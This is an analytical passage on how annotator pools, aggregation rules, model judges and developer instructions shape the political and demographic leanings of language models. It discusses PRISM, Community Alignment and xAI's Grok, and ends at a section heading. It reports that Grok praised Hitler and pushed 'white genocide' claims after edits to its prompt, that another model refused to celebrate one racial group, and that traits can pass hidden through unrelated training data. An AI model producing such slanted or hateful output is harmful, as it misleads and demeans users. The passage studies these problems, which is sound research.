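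Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more easily, so an assistant could learn to speak well of Black people while still judging speakers of the dialect differently.

SFT before DPO made the associations still harder to change. In matched pairs of tweets with the same meaning, DPO alone shifted the trait scores by an average of 0.175, or a 19% change in relative probability. DPO after SFT shifted them by 0.053, or about 5%. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3, which had far more fine-tuning, came closer to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but it linked nearly all traits more strongly to mainstream English. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current methods are inadequate for removing hidden biases.

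That conclusion may be too strong, because the preference data was not designed to remove this bias. Translating part of the data into African American English exposed the model to more of the dialect but did not specifically reward equal treatment of its speakers. The researchers also updated only a small set of added parameters and tried few training settings.

*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' values changed little during preference training after SFT, and suggests that the data explain why. In two widely used preference datasets, including Anthropic's, most pairs of preferred and rejected answers differed in length, tone or style but took nearly the same position. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing a model's values. By contrast, when Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conservative text, its scores on political tests moved to the right. An inherited bias may therefore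 survive because few training examples counter it. A fairer test of preference training would use pairs of answers that differ only in how they treat a speaker of the dialect.

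## PRISM and Community Alignment: preferences from more kinds of people

Preference data can correct biases a model learned in pretraining only if the annotators hold different views and the answers they compare differ on the points where the annotators disagree. The data for the first assistants met neither condition well, because a few dozen people did most of the judging and the answers they compared usually came from closely related models. Two later public datasets were built to improve on this. PRISM recruited far more varied annotators, and Community Alignment also varied the answers.

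### Who is sampled and which model wins

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They set aside at least 300 places each for British and American samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They filled the rest through 33 studies in other countries, with quotas that gave each world region a similar share.

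Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on an issue that divided their community or country. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to the participant's profile. All the participants spoke English and did paid online tasks, and the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

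Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, and found that the ranking depended on whose ratings they counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only people in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places when they counted only people in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven with only people in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those where people could choose any subject, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

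Some of this movement is noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models ranked almost equally. The British and American samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for all other regions. A shift of several ranks on one continent could therefore partly reflect who happened to sign up.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They had a sample of participants pick its favourite model, then checked how the wider population had rated that model. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a poorly rated one. In the American data, models chosen by samples of 100 men served the whole population worse than those chosen by representative samples of 100. Models chosen by samples of 100 White participants served the whole population better on average than those chosen by representative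 samples, but served non-White participants worse. The most popular model in the American sample was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time, usually against three other models.

### People differ more than models do

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models' answers vary as much as people's preferences. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had prepared the other three, two to express opposing values and one to strike a balance between them.

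Most of the requests concerned two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from international surveys. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to "secular-rational" ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. An answer at one end of a scale scored 0, a balanced answer 0.5 and an answer at the other end 1. Each participant's position on a scale was the average score of the answers they chose.

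Participants in each of the five countries varied widely on both scales, while the countries differed little from one another. Recruiting from more countries would therefore not be enough to capture the differences between participants. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were much more alike, and all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values when they wrote in English. Only 41% of participants fell within the range the models covered.

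The 41% probably exaggerates the gap. If the requests were split equally between the two scales, each participant saw only about seven per scale. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically score about 0.15 from the centre, so some of the spread among participants is chance. The main analysis also excluded every case in which a participant preferred Llama's ordinary answer, the most direct sign of satisfaction with a current model. But chance doesn't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way on both scales.

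### Answers that nobody offered

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want words of faith, and others would want secular advice about healing. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the one she dislikes least. Her choice may reflect a preference for warmer or shorter answers, but the reward model can't learn anything about faith from it. Recruiting more religious annotators would only add more data of the same kind.

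Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently. If a model gave a religious answer a hypothetical 5% of the time, a set of four would include at least one only 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Drawing the four from different models doesn't help if all of them rarely give religious answers. In the researchers' tests, sets of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models.

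Their remedy is "negatively correlated sampling", in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to write four answers in one response that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes the answers one after another, it can make each one differ from those before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

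To see whether this helps in training, Zhang and colleagues paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and DPO. Each figure is a win rate, or how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

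| Value to be learned | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, four varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped somewhat with traditional and survival values but not with the other two. Asking one model for varied answers helped much more with all four. This fits the earlier finding that preference training has little effect on a model's values when the answers in each pair take nearly the same position.

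However, this test used no human preferences. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the training signal was much cleaner than real annotators would provide. The varied answers also reflect how one model portrays diverse values. A religious person might prefer the secular answer because the religious one seems like a caricature, and the data would then understate how much she wanted an answer that took her faith seriously.

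Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation began with three varied answers and one ordinary answer from Llama, and annotators were instructed to rely only on their own opinion. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. In PRISM, one person usually judged each prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

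The dataset is less informative about politics. Llama wrote the shared prompts, and the instructions it was given ruled out politics, hate speech and civil rights, among other subjects, so political disagreement could enter mainly through prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

After recording a disagreement, a developer needs a rule for turning it into a training signal. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A, which prefers secular comfort, and 20% to group B, which prefers religious comfort. The table gives invented rewards from 0 to 10 for three answers to the user struggling with a loss. The last three columns show how three rules would score each answer.

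| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average of all annotators | Worst-off group | Jury of 3 from A and 9 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 1 | **7.4** | 1 | 3 |
| Offers both | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6 |
| Religious | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 | **7** |

Each rule gives a different answer. Averaging, which ordinary RLHF roughly does, selects the secular answer because group A is larger. This produces the highest total satisfaction but leaves group B's members with an answer they rate at 1.

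The second rule comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They train a separate reward model for each group, and train the assistant to maximize

lowest group's average reward − penalty for drifting from the starting model

At each step, training raises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. If nobody has recorded the groups, the method finds them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

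Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. By the minority's standards, an assistant trained on that reward model beat the original model on 45% of test prompts. MaxMin training raised this to 60%, and the majority did no worse (57.5%, against 55% with the single reward model). The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Simulated groups with clear-cut tastes are also easier to separate than real people, whose group membership predicts their ratings poorly.

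MaxMin sacrifices total satisfaction. In the example, 80% of people get an answer they rate three points lower so that the other 20% can get one they rate five points higher. A group of 1% would have the same power, so the result depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups. *MPO (2025)*, which proposes an alternative that takes less compute, adds that MaxMin needs several reward models and can be unstable to train.

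Another difficulty is that comparisons determine only the differences between an annotator group's scores, so each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 8 points to every answer's score in group B's reward model would not change anyone's preferences, but the worst-off group's reward would then be highest for the secular answer. The developer must decide what counts as equal satisfaction across groups before using the rule to protect the worst-off group.

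In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) propose the third rule, which they designed for toxicity classifiers. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury (12 people by default) by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median of those averages.

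Predicting each annotator's ratings worked much better than predicting a general consensus. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical error fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and for Black annotators from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81. Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse those of 16 moderators. The proportion of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

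In the example, a developer who thinks believers have most at stake gives group B nine seats, and the jury picks the religious answer. With six seats each, it would pick the answer that offers both. The developer's judgement, rather than the number of people on each side, determines how much weight each side gets. At least the seats make that judgement visible, whereas an ordinary annotator pool gives some groups more weight without anyone having chosen to. Using a jury for an assistant would require personal details about annotators and many judgements from each one. Community Alignment, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, suits this better than PRISM, with 19.

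### Ratings without a settled preference

All three rules assume that a rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for identical answers to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers searched for inconsistent cases, so the count doesn't measure how common the problem is.

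Their main test used data from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of the same 150 requests was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues first compared three pairs of requests that, in their view, differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. They then sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each annotator a score for each theme:

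inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random groups of the same annotator's ratings

A score near 1 means the theme did not affect how widely the ratings varied. To imitate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

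This figure is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, which would be 11% of 150, and doesn't explain the difference. It also lists 11 flips when only the less consistent half voted. The researchers did not compare these results with a randomly chosen half, so some of the flips could come from using a smaller pool. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, for which a few votes can change the verdict. Ordinary preference data with more clear-cut cases would probably produce fewer flips.

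The measure may also count careful judgement as inconsistency. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one annotator rates a mild question about animal cruelty at 20 and a request for a graphic story at 90, while another rates everything on the subject at 90. The first annotator gets a higher inconsistency score for distinguishing between the requests than the second gets for reacting only to the topic. This could help explain why annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the same gap as evidence that unstable judgements make the data too permissive.

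Filtering could also remove some groups more than others, which would undo the work of recruiting them. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for this and found that race, gender, age, education, income and politics barely predicted inconsistency. This is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis covered only 97 annotators, too few to rule out moderate differences for small groups. A filter can also remove a point of view without removing a demographic group, and this one mainly removed people who saw less harm in the requests. In the same data, Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, so in a larger or different pool such a filter might well remove more people from these groups.

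Repeating some items is a fairer test, because it catches people who contradict themselves without penalizing a permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, which would add 5 to 10% to the cost. Repeating items in separate sessions could also show whether stress or working conditions change how people rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) raise this possibility in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* but have not tested it.

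The case for checking stability is strong even if the 18.6% figure is too high. Giving a minority's ratings more weight also gives more weight to any noise in those ratings, and less of that noise averages out when the group has fewer annotators.

### Use in deployed assistants

Researchers have trained experimental models on PRISM, including the national reward models of Oh et al. It is less clear whether any deployed assistant has been trained on PRISM or Community Alignment. Kirk et al. and Zhang et al. present their datasets as research resources and do not identify a commercial product trained on them. Both datasets are public, so a company could use them without announcing it.

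## Language models as annotators

While researchers were recruiting wider pools of annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment, many developers were replacing annotators with language models. A model belongs to no demographic group, but people's judgements influenced its training, and people write the instructions it follows when it ranks answers.

### How much models write and rank

Lambert reports that in most popular open datasets for DPO and similar methods, a leading model picks the better and worse of other models' answers. *Olmo 3* documents a recent pipeline in which people ranked none of the preference data. Its last stage, reinforcement learning, used 171,950 prompts for the standard 7-billion-parameter assistant. Programs checked the answers to the 122,000 prompts on mathematics, code and precise instructions, and Qwen3 32B scored the answers to the other 49,950, which were general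 conversation.

Even a model meant to represent a particular culture may be fine-tuned mainly on data generated by another model. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) cites one whose fine-tuning data was more than half synthetic. Commercial developers publish too little about their data to give a comparable figure, but they still keep their human preference data private, so people probably do more of the ranking for their models.

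### Where people still decide

OLMo 3's preference data reuses prompts from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset annotated by GPT-4. Its 63,967 prompts came from six public datasets, and four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each one. GPT-4 received all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had to give a reason for each score.

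The researchers chose these four qualities and told GPT-4 what each score meant. They also wrote sample principles to vary how the 17 models answered, and GPT-4 wrote more in the same style. None of the four qualities directly concerns politics or religion, so GPT-4's scores on contested questions must have depended largely on its own training. That training included human feedback, but OpenAI has not disclosed who provided it.

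To check the scores against people's choices, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone. It picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human preference datasets. Adding human preference data to the training raised this to 71.0%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often, on 72.6% of comparisons. But a good average could hide a consistent slant on the few pairs that concern religion or politics. UltraRM, the version trained on both kinds of data, favoured stereotyped sentences in Elle's tests, and that bias could have come from GPT-4, the human annotators or the base model.

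OLMo 3's developers told Qwen3 32B to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, and to be "as objective as possible". They intervened when they disliked the results. For example, GPT-4.1 tended to favour longer answers, so they removed conversational pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. This lowered some benchmark scores, but the developers nearly always preferred the shorter answers in informal "vibe tests". They also used these tests to help choose the final version, so their own tastes affected the assistant even though they labelled none of the preference data.

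A pipeline can also choose the preferred answer without a judge, as OLMo 3's did for many of its preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Always preferring the larger model's answer worked about as well as using GPT-4o's judgments, except on one chat benchmark. But the benchmarks measured ability, and the rule isn't necessarily neutral. If larger models give more cautious or more left-leaning answers, it rewards those traits along with quality.

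### Which annotators the models agree with

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested whether models' labels agree more with some groups of annotators than with others. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, using three prompts for each. Two datasets concerned toxicity, one politeness, and one the offensiveness of the Reddit comments that Pei and Jurgens had studied. They then checked whether each of the 75,223 model labels matched those of individual human annotators.

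The estimated probability that the models agreed with annotators stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group defined by gender, race or education. No group had consistently higher agreement. For example, the models agreed more often with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less often on toxicity in social media posts.

Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' agreement far better. Brown and colleagues measured it as

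disagreement = −(sum of p × log p) / log n

where p is the share of annotators who chose a label and n is the number of labels. The score is zero when everyone agrees and rises as opinions spread out. Part of this result is arithmetic, because when people split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", a model can match only half of them.

The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Suppose 40% of one group and 45% of another call a post toxic. Whichever label a model gives, its agreement with the two groups differs by only five points. Demographics explained little of the variation in the offensiveness ratings, as Hu and Collier found, so large gaps in agreement were unlikely whatever the models' biases. The researchers also combined all non-White annotators into one group and did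 not examine politics, religion or beliefs about race, although such beliefs can predict labels better than an annotator's race does.

A model can also be unfair to writers without agreeing more with any one group of annotators, for example by rating African American English as more toxic than equivalent text in mainstream English.

### Strong opinions labelled as neutral

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter models label the political stance of 280 tweets about abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets "against", 16.4% "favour" and 16.1% "none". The study used four prompts, including one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labelling function instead of an assistant, and one that let it reason before answering.

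| Share labelled "against" under each prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety and fairness stressed | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Model described as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

All three models moved tweets from "against" towards "none" under every prompt. Kotte suspects social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the acceptable answer rather than the accurate one. Random guessing alone can't explain Zephyr's result, since guessing would label a third of the tweets "against". But a small model might also choose "none" because it misses sarcasm or an implied position. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes. One set of tweets also can't show whether the pattern holds for other political subjects.

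The models did not avoid every strong label. In another set of tweets, 43.0% were hate speech, but Mistral estimated 75.2%. Zephyr estimated exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, so a developer who checked only the total would have thought it accurate.

Brown and colleagues compared how often the models agreed with different groups, whereas Kotte compared the models' label totals with people's, so both results can be true. Suppose men and women label 100 tweets identically, with 68 "against", 16 "favour" and 16 "none". A model that changes 24 of the "against" labels to "none" and copies the rest agrees with each group on 76 tweets, but it reduces apparent opposition from 68% to 44%.

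Such an error can favor one side even though it may look balanced. In this example, the ratio of opponents to supporters falls from over 4:1 to under 3:1. A judge with the same tendency might also score firm answers lower than hedged ones when producing preference data. Kotte's audit doesn't test this, because labelling a tweet's position is a different task from choosing the better answer.

### From one generation of models to the next

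Model annotators can remove, preserve or amplify an earlier human slant, depending partly on how heavily each round of training weights the reward. Suppose people prefer answer X to answer Y 60% of the time, and a model trained on their choices then judges the data for a second model. If each starting model is equally likely to write X or Y, and each judge prefers X as often as it would write X, every round raises the odds of X to the power of the reward weight, so a weight above 1 amplifies the slant, a weight of 1 preserves it, and a weight below 1 shrinks it.

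| Source of the preference (invented) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| First model | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| Second model | 53% | 60% | 97% |

The slant fades when the weight is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Real judges don't rank exactly as they write, and new written criteria could weaken or reverse the slant. But a judge that always gives the same verdict could turn a 60% preference into 100% in one step, discarding the disagreement that a group of people would have recorded.

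No published experiment appears to have followed a measured slant from human annotators through several generations of model judges. The nearest experiments train models on text that earlier models wrote. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained each later generation only on articles written by the previous one. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first fine-tuned model's articles right-leaning. The share rose to 67.6% by generation 6 and then levelled off.

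The balanced articles can't explain a rightward shift, but GPT-2 already leaned right before fine-tuning, when 46.8% of its articles were right-leaning and about 5% were left-leaning. The shift went well beyond that starting point, perhaps because the study used deterministic text generation, which can suppress less likely continuations.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) found in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* that amplification does not always occur. They ran a similar experiment for 20 generations with tweets by US senators, adding new human tweets along the way. They varied the balance of left- and right-wing tweets and used a Llama model to score the results. Strong leans in either direction shrank, a moderate left lean grew, and a moderate right lean became a left lean. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer.

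A pull towards one point slightly left of centre would produce all of these different outcomes. On an invented scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), suppose training moves the average halfway towards −0.2. Starting points of −0.8, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.8 would end at −0.5, −0.15, −0.05 and +0.3. The pull could come from the base models' own lean, or it could be a measurement error if the Llama model scored neutral tweets as slightly left-wing.

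Gender bias can also grow when a model learns from its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on biographies from 28 occupations. They measured the gap between men's and women's biographies in how well the model recognised each occupation. When the model trained on its own continuations of human-written openings, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 in five rounds. When it trained only on human text, the score stayed at about 11 to 13.

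When the model instead wrote whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell back to 13.45. But by then its general-knowledge score had dropped to about the level of guessing, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. The evidence for growing bias is also mixed. After five rounds of training on continuations, the model preferred stereotyped sentences in 55.6% of test pairs, down from 57.8%.

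These experiments used models of about two billion parameters or fewer, and none trained the models on ranked answers. They show that repeated training can amplify a slant, but not how much of the human feedback used to train InstructGPT or GPT-4 remains in a current assistant. Among the SFT answers that other models wrote for OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one, so a slant could spread through their visible content.

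A trait can also spread through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that favourite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism is unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and so challenges how general it is. The effect also depends on both models sharing a base model. OLMo 3 has a different base model from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so the effect is unlikely to explain its politics.

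## Developers who set the politics of the rules: xAI and the US government

A human or model annotator that faithfully follows a developer's guidelines can pass on the developer's politics. The best-documented case is xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop the chatbot Grok, because reporters obtained some of its instructions to annotators. In July 2025, the US government also set political conditions for the language models it buys.

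### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI calls its annotators "AI tutors". A 2025 investigation by Business Insider drew on internal documents and on interviews with workers. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, reports that the documents told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Under these rules, Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but it should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Tutors were to avoid some subjects unless a user raised them, including racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia, which the documents called "social phobias".

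Some workers told Business Insider that, as they read the rules, the training seemed to favour right-wing views. xAI describes its aim differently, writing in a July 2025 statement carried by CBS News that it "is training only truth-seeking". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". In his view, changes to Grok's training would correct an existing slant.

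A rule can create a slant without telling annotators which side to favour, if it directs their attention to one kind of fault. Suppose tutors compare a neutral answer with a slanted one, and notice a left slant 80% of the time and a right slant 40% of the time. If they choose the neutral answer when they notice a slant and pick at random otherwise, they will prefer the neutral answer to the left-slanted one in 90% of comparisons and to the right-slanted one in 70%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the left-slanted answer scores 2.20 below the neutral one and the right-slanted answer 0.85 below it. At a reward weight of 1, a starting model that gave both slanted answers equally often would end up giving the right-slanted one almost four times as often as the left-slanted one. OpenAI's instructions to its first contractors about biased and toxic language could have worked the same way in the opposite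 direction.

Nobody outside xAI can tell whether this happened to Grok. The reporters saw instructions but not ratings, and the company has published no comparison of models trained with and without the rules. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero points for disclosure of how it acquires training data, including through human annotation. The rules may also have changed since. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its annotation team, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, while continuing to hire specialist tutors in fields such as medicine and finance.

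### Editing the system prompt

Developers can also change a chatbot's politics without annotators by editing the system prompt, which is text they place before every conversation. The edit takes effect at once, is easy to undo and doesn't change the trained model. Annotation rules work more slowly, through the preference data, and their effect stays in the model until someone trains it again.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the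 prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A few days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts, and xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline.

The evidence that the prompt was responsible is strong for the first two incidents, because the odd behaviour matched a specific instruction, but weaker for July. The new instruction applied only to claims that were "well substantiated", and xAI may have changed other things too, since Musk had announced on 4 July that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Musk blamed Grok's eagerness to please users. Snoswell considers the prompt a likely key factor, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out the other explanations. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral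 Political Answers* (2025) describes a New York Times analysis of thousands of Grok's responses, which found that they shifted with Musk's interventions.

System prompts also complicate political testing. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the prompt that xAI deployed with Grok 4. If a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, the prompt allows Grok to ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Multiple-choice political tests force a format in this way, so researchers who test the model through its API, without this prompt, could get different results from someone using the app.

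### What the US order requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

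The order defines DEI broadly to include suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different races or sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. The definition also includes "concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies instructions in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, materials for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a card summarising the model, system or data. They may ask for more, such as system prompts, content filters, steps in pretraining or fine-tuning that affect factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests. A vendor that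 refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model.

Compliance therefore depends largely on the vendor's own documents. The order also tells the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer could deliberately build in a political judgement and meet that requirement by disclosing it, although the general duty to be nonpartisan would still apply.

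Neither text mentions annotators. An agency that asks about fine-tuning might learn something about them, but the guidance doesn't require a vendor to reveal who they were or what instructions they received. Agencies may also ask about any training or development outside the United States, including the type of activity and the country. That could plausibly cover annotation abroad, such as the work of InstructGPT's Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors, but the agency would learn where the annotators were, not what opinions they held. A data card may describe the pretraining text, but vendors can supply another kind of card instead.

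The word "intentionally" further narrows what the order covers. If a model absorbed a left lean from web pages, or from annotators who were free to use their own judgement, the developer did not deliberately encode it. Written instructions to look for one side's faults, like those at xAI, come much closer to what the order forbids.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the guidance as in force until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office extends it. There appears to be no public case of an agency cancelling a contract under the order.

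### The dispute over the order

The administration supports the order with three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The administration concludes that developers had put social goals above accuracy. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private products, but says the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to an agenda.

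Merve Hickok, whose organisation advises governments on AI policy, agrees that the government's models should be nonpartisan, but argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) that the guidance will not achieve this. Vendors evaluate themselves, and users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most large developers already had contracts. She also doubts that a language model can meet a truthfulness requirement, since it reproduces patterns in text and has no mechanism for checking facts.

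Grok is Hickok's main example. xAI signed an 18-month federal contract in September 2025, and the administration kept expanding its use of Grok despite the model's posts about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok responds that no repercussions had followed. The exemption for national security could explain some of the Defense Department's use of Grok, but not civilian agencies' use of it.

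Other critics reject the premise that diversity is a dogma. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes Representative Jackson, who chairs the congressional caucus on diversity, equity and inclusion. Jackson describes these principles as "the lived experiences of millions of Americans" and says they are rooted in the Constitution's unfinished promises.

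The order's examples are good evidence that a developer's instructions can distort factual output. Its definition of DEI is harder to defend as neutral because it classes the concept of systemic racism as ideology before considering the research. Whether systemic racism exists, and how much it explains, is partly a research question. In the OLMo 3 data, much of the apparent left lean also concerned equality and respect, so a developer that removed everything on the order's list could also remove ordinary courtesy.

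### How chatbots did in 2026

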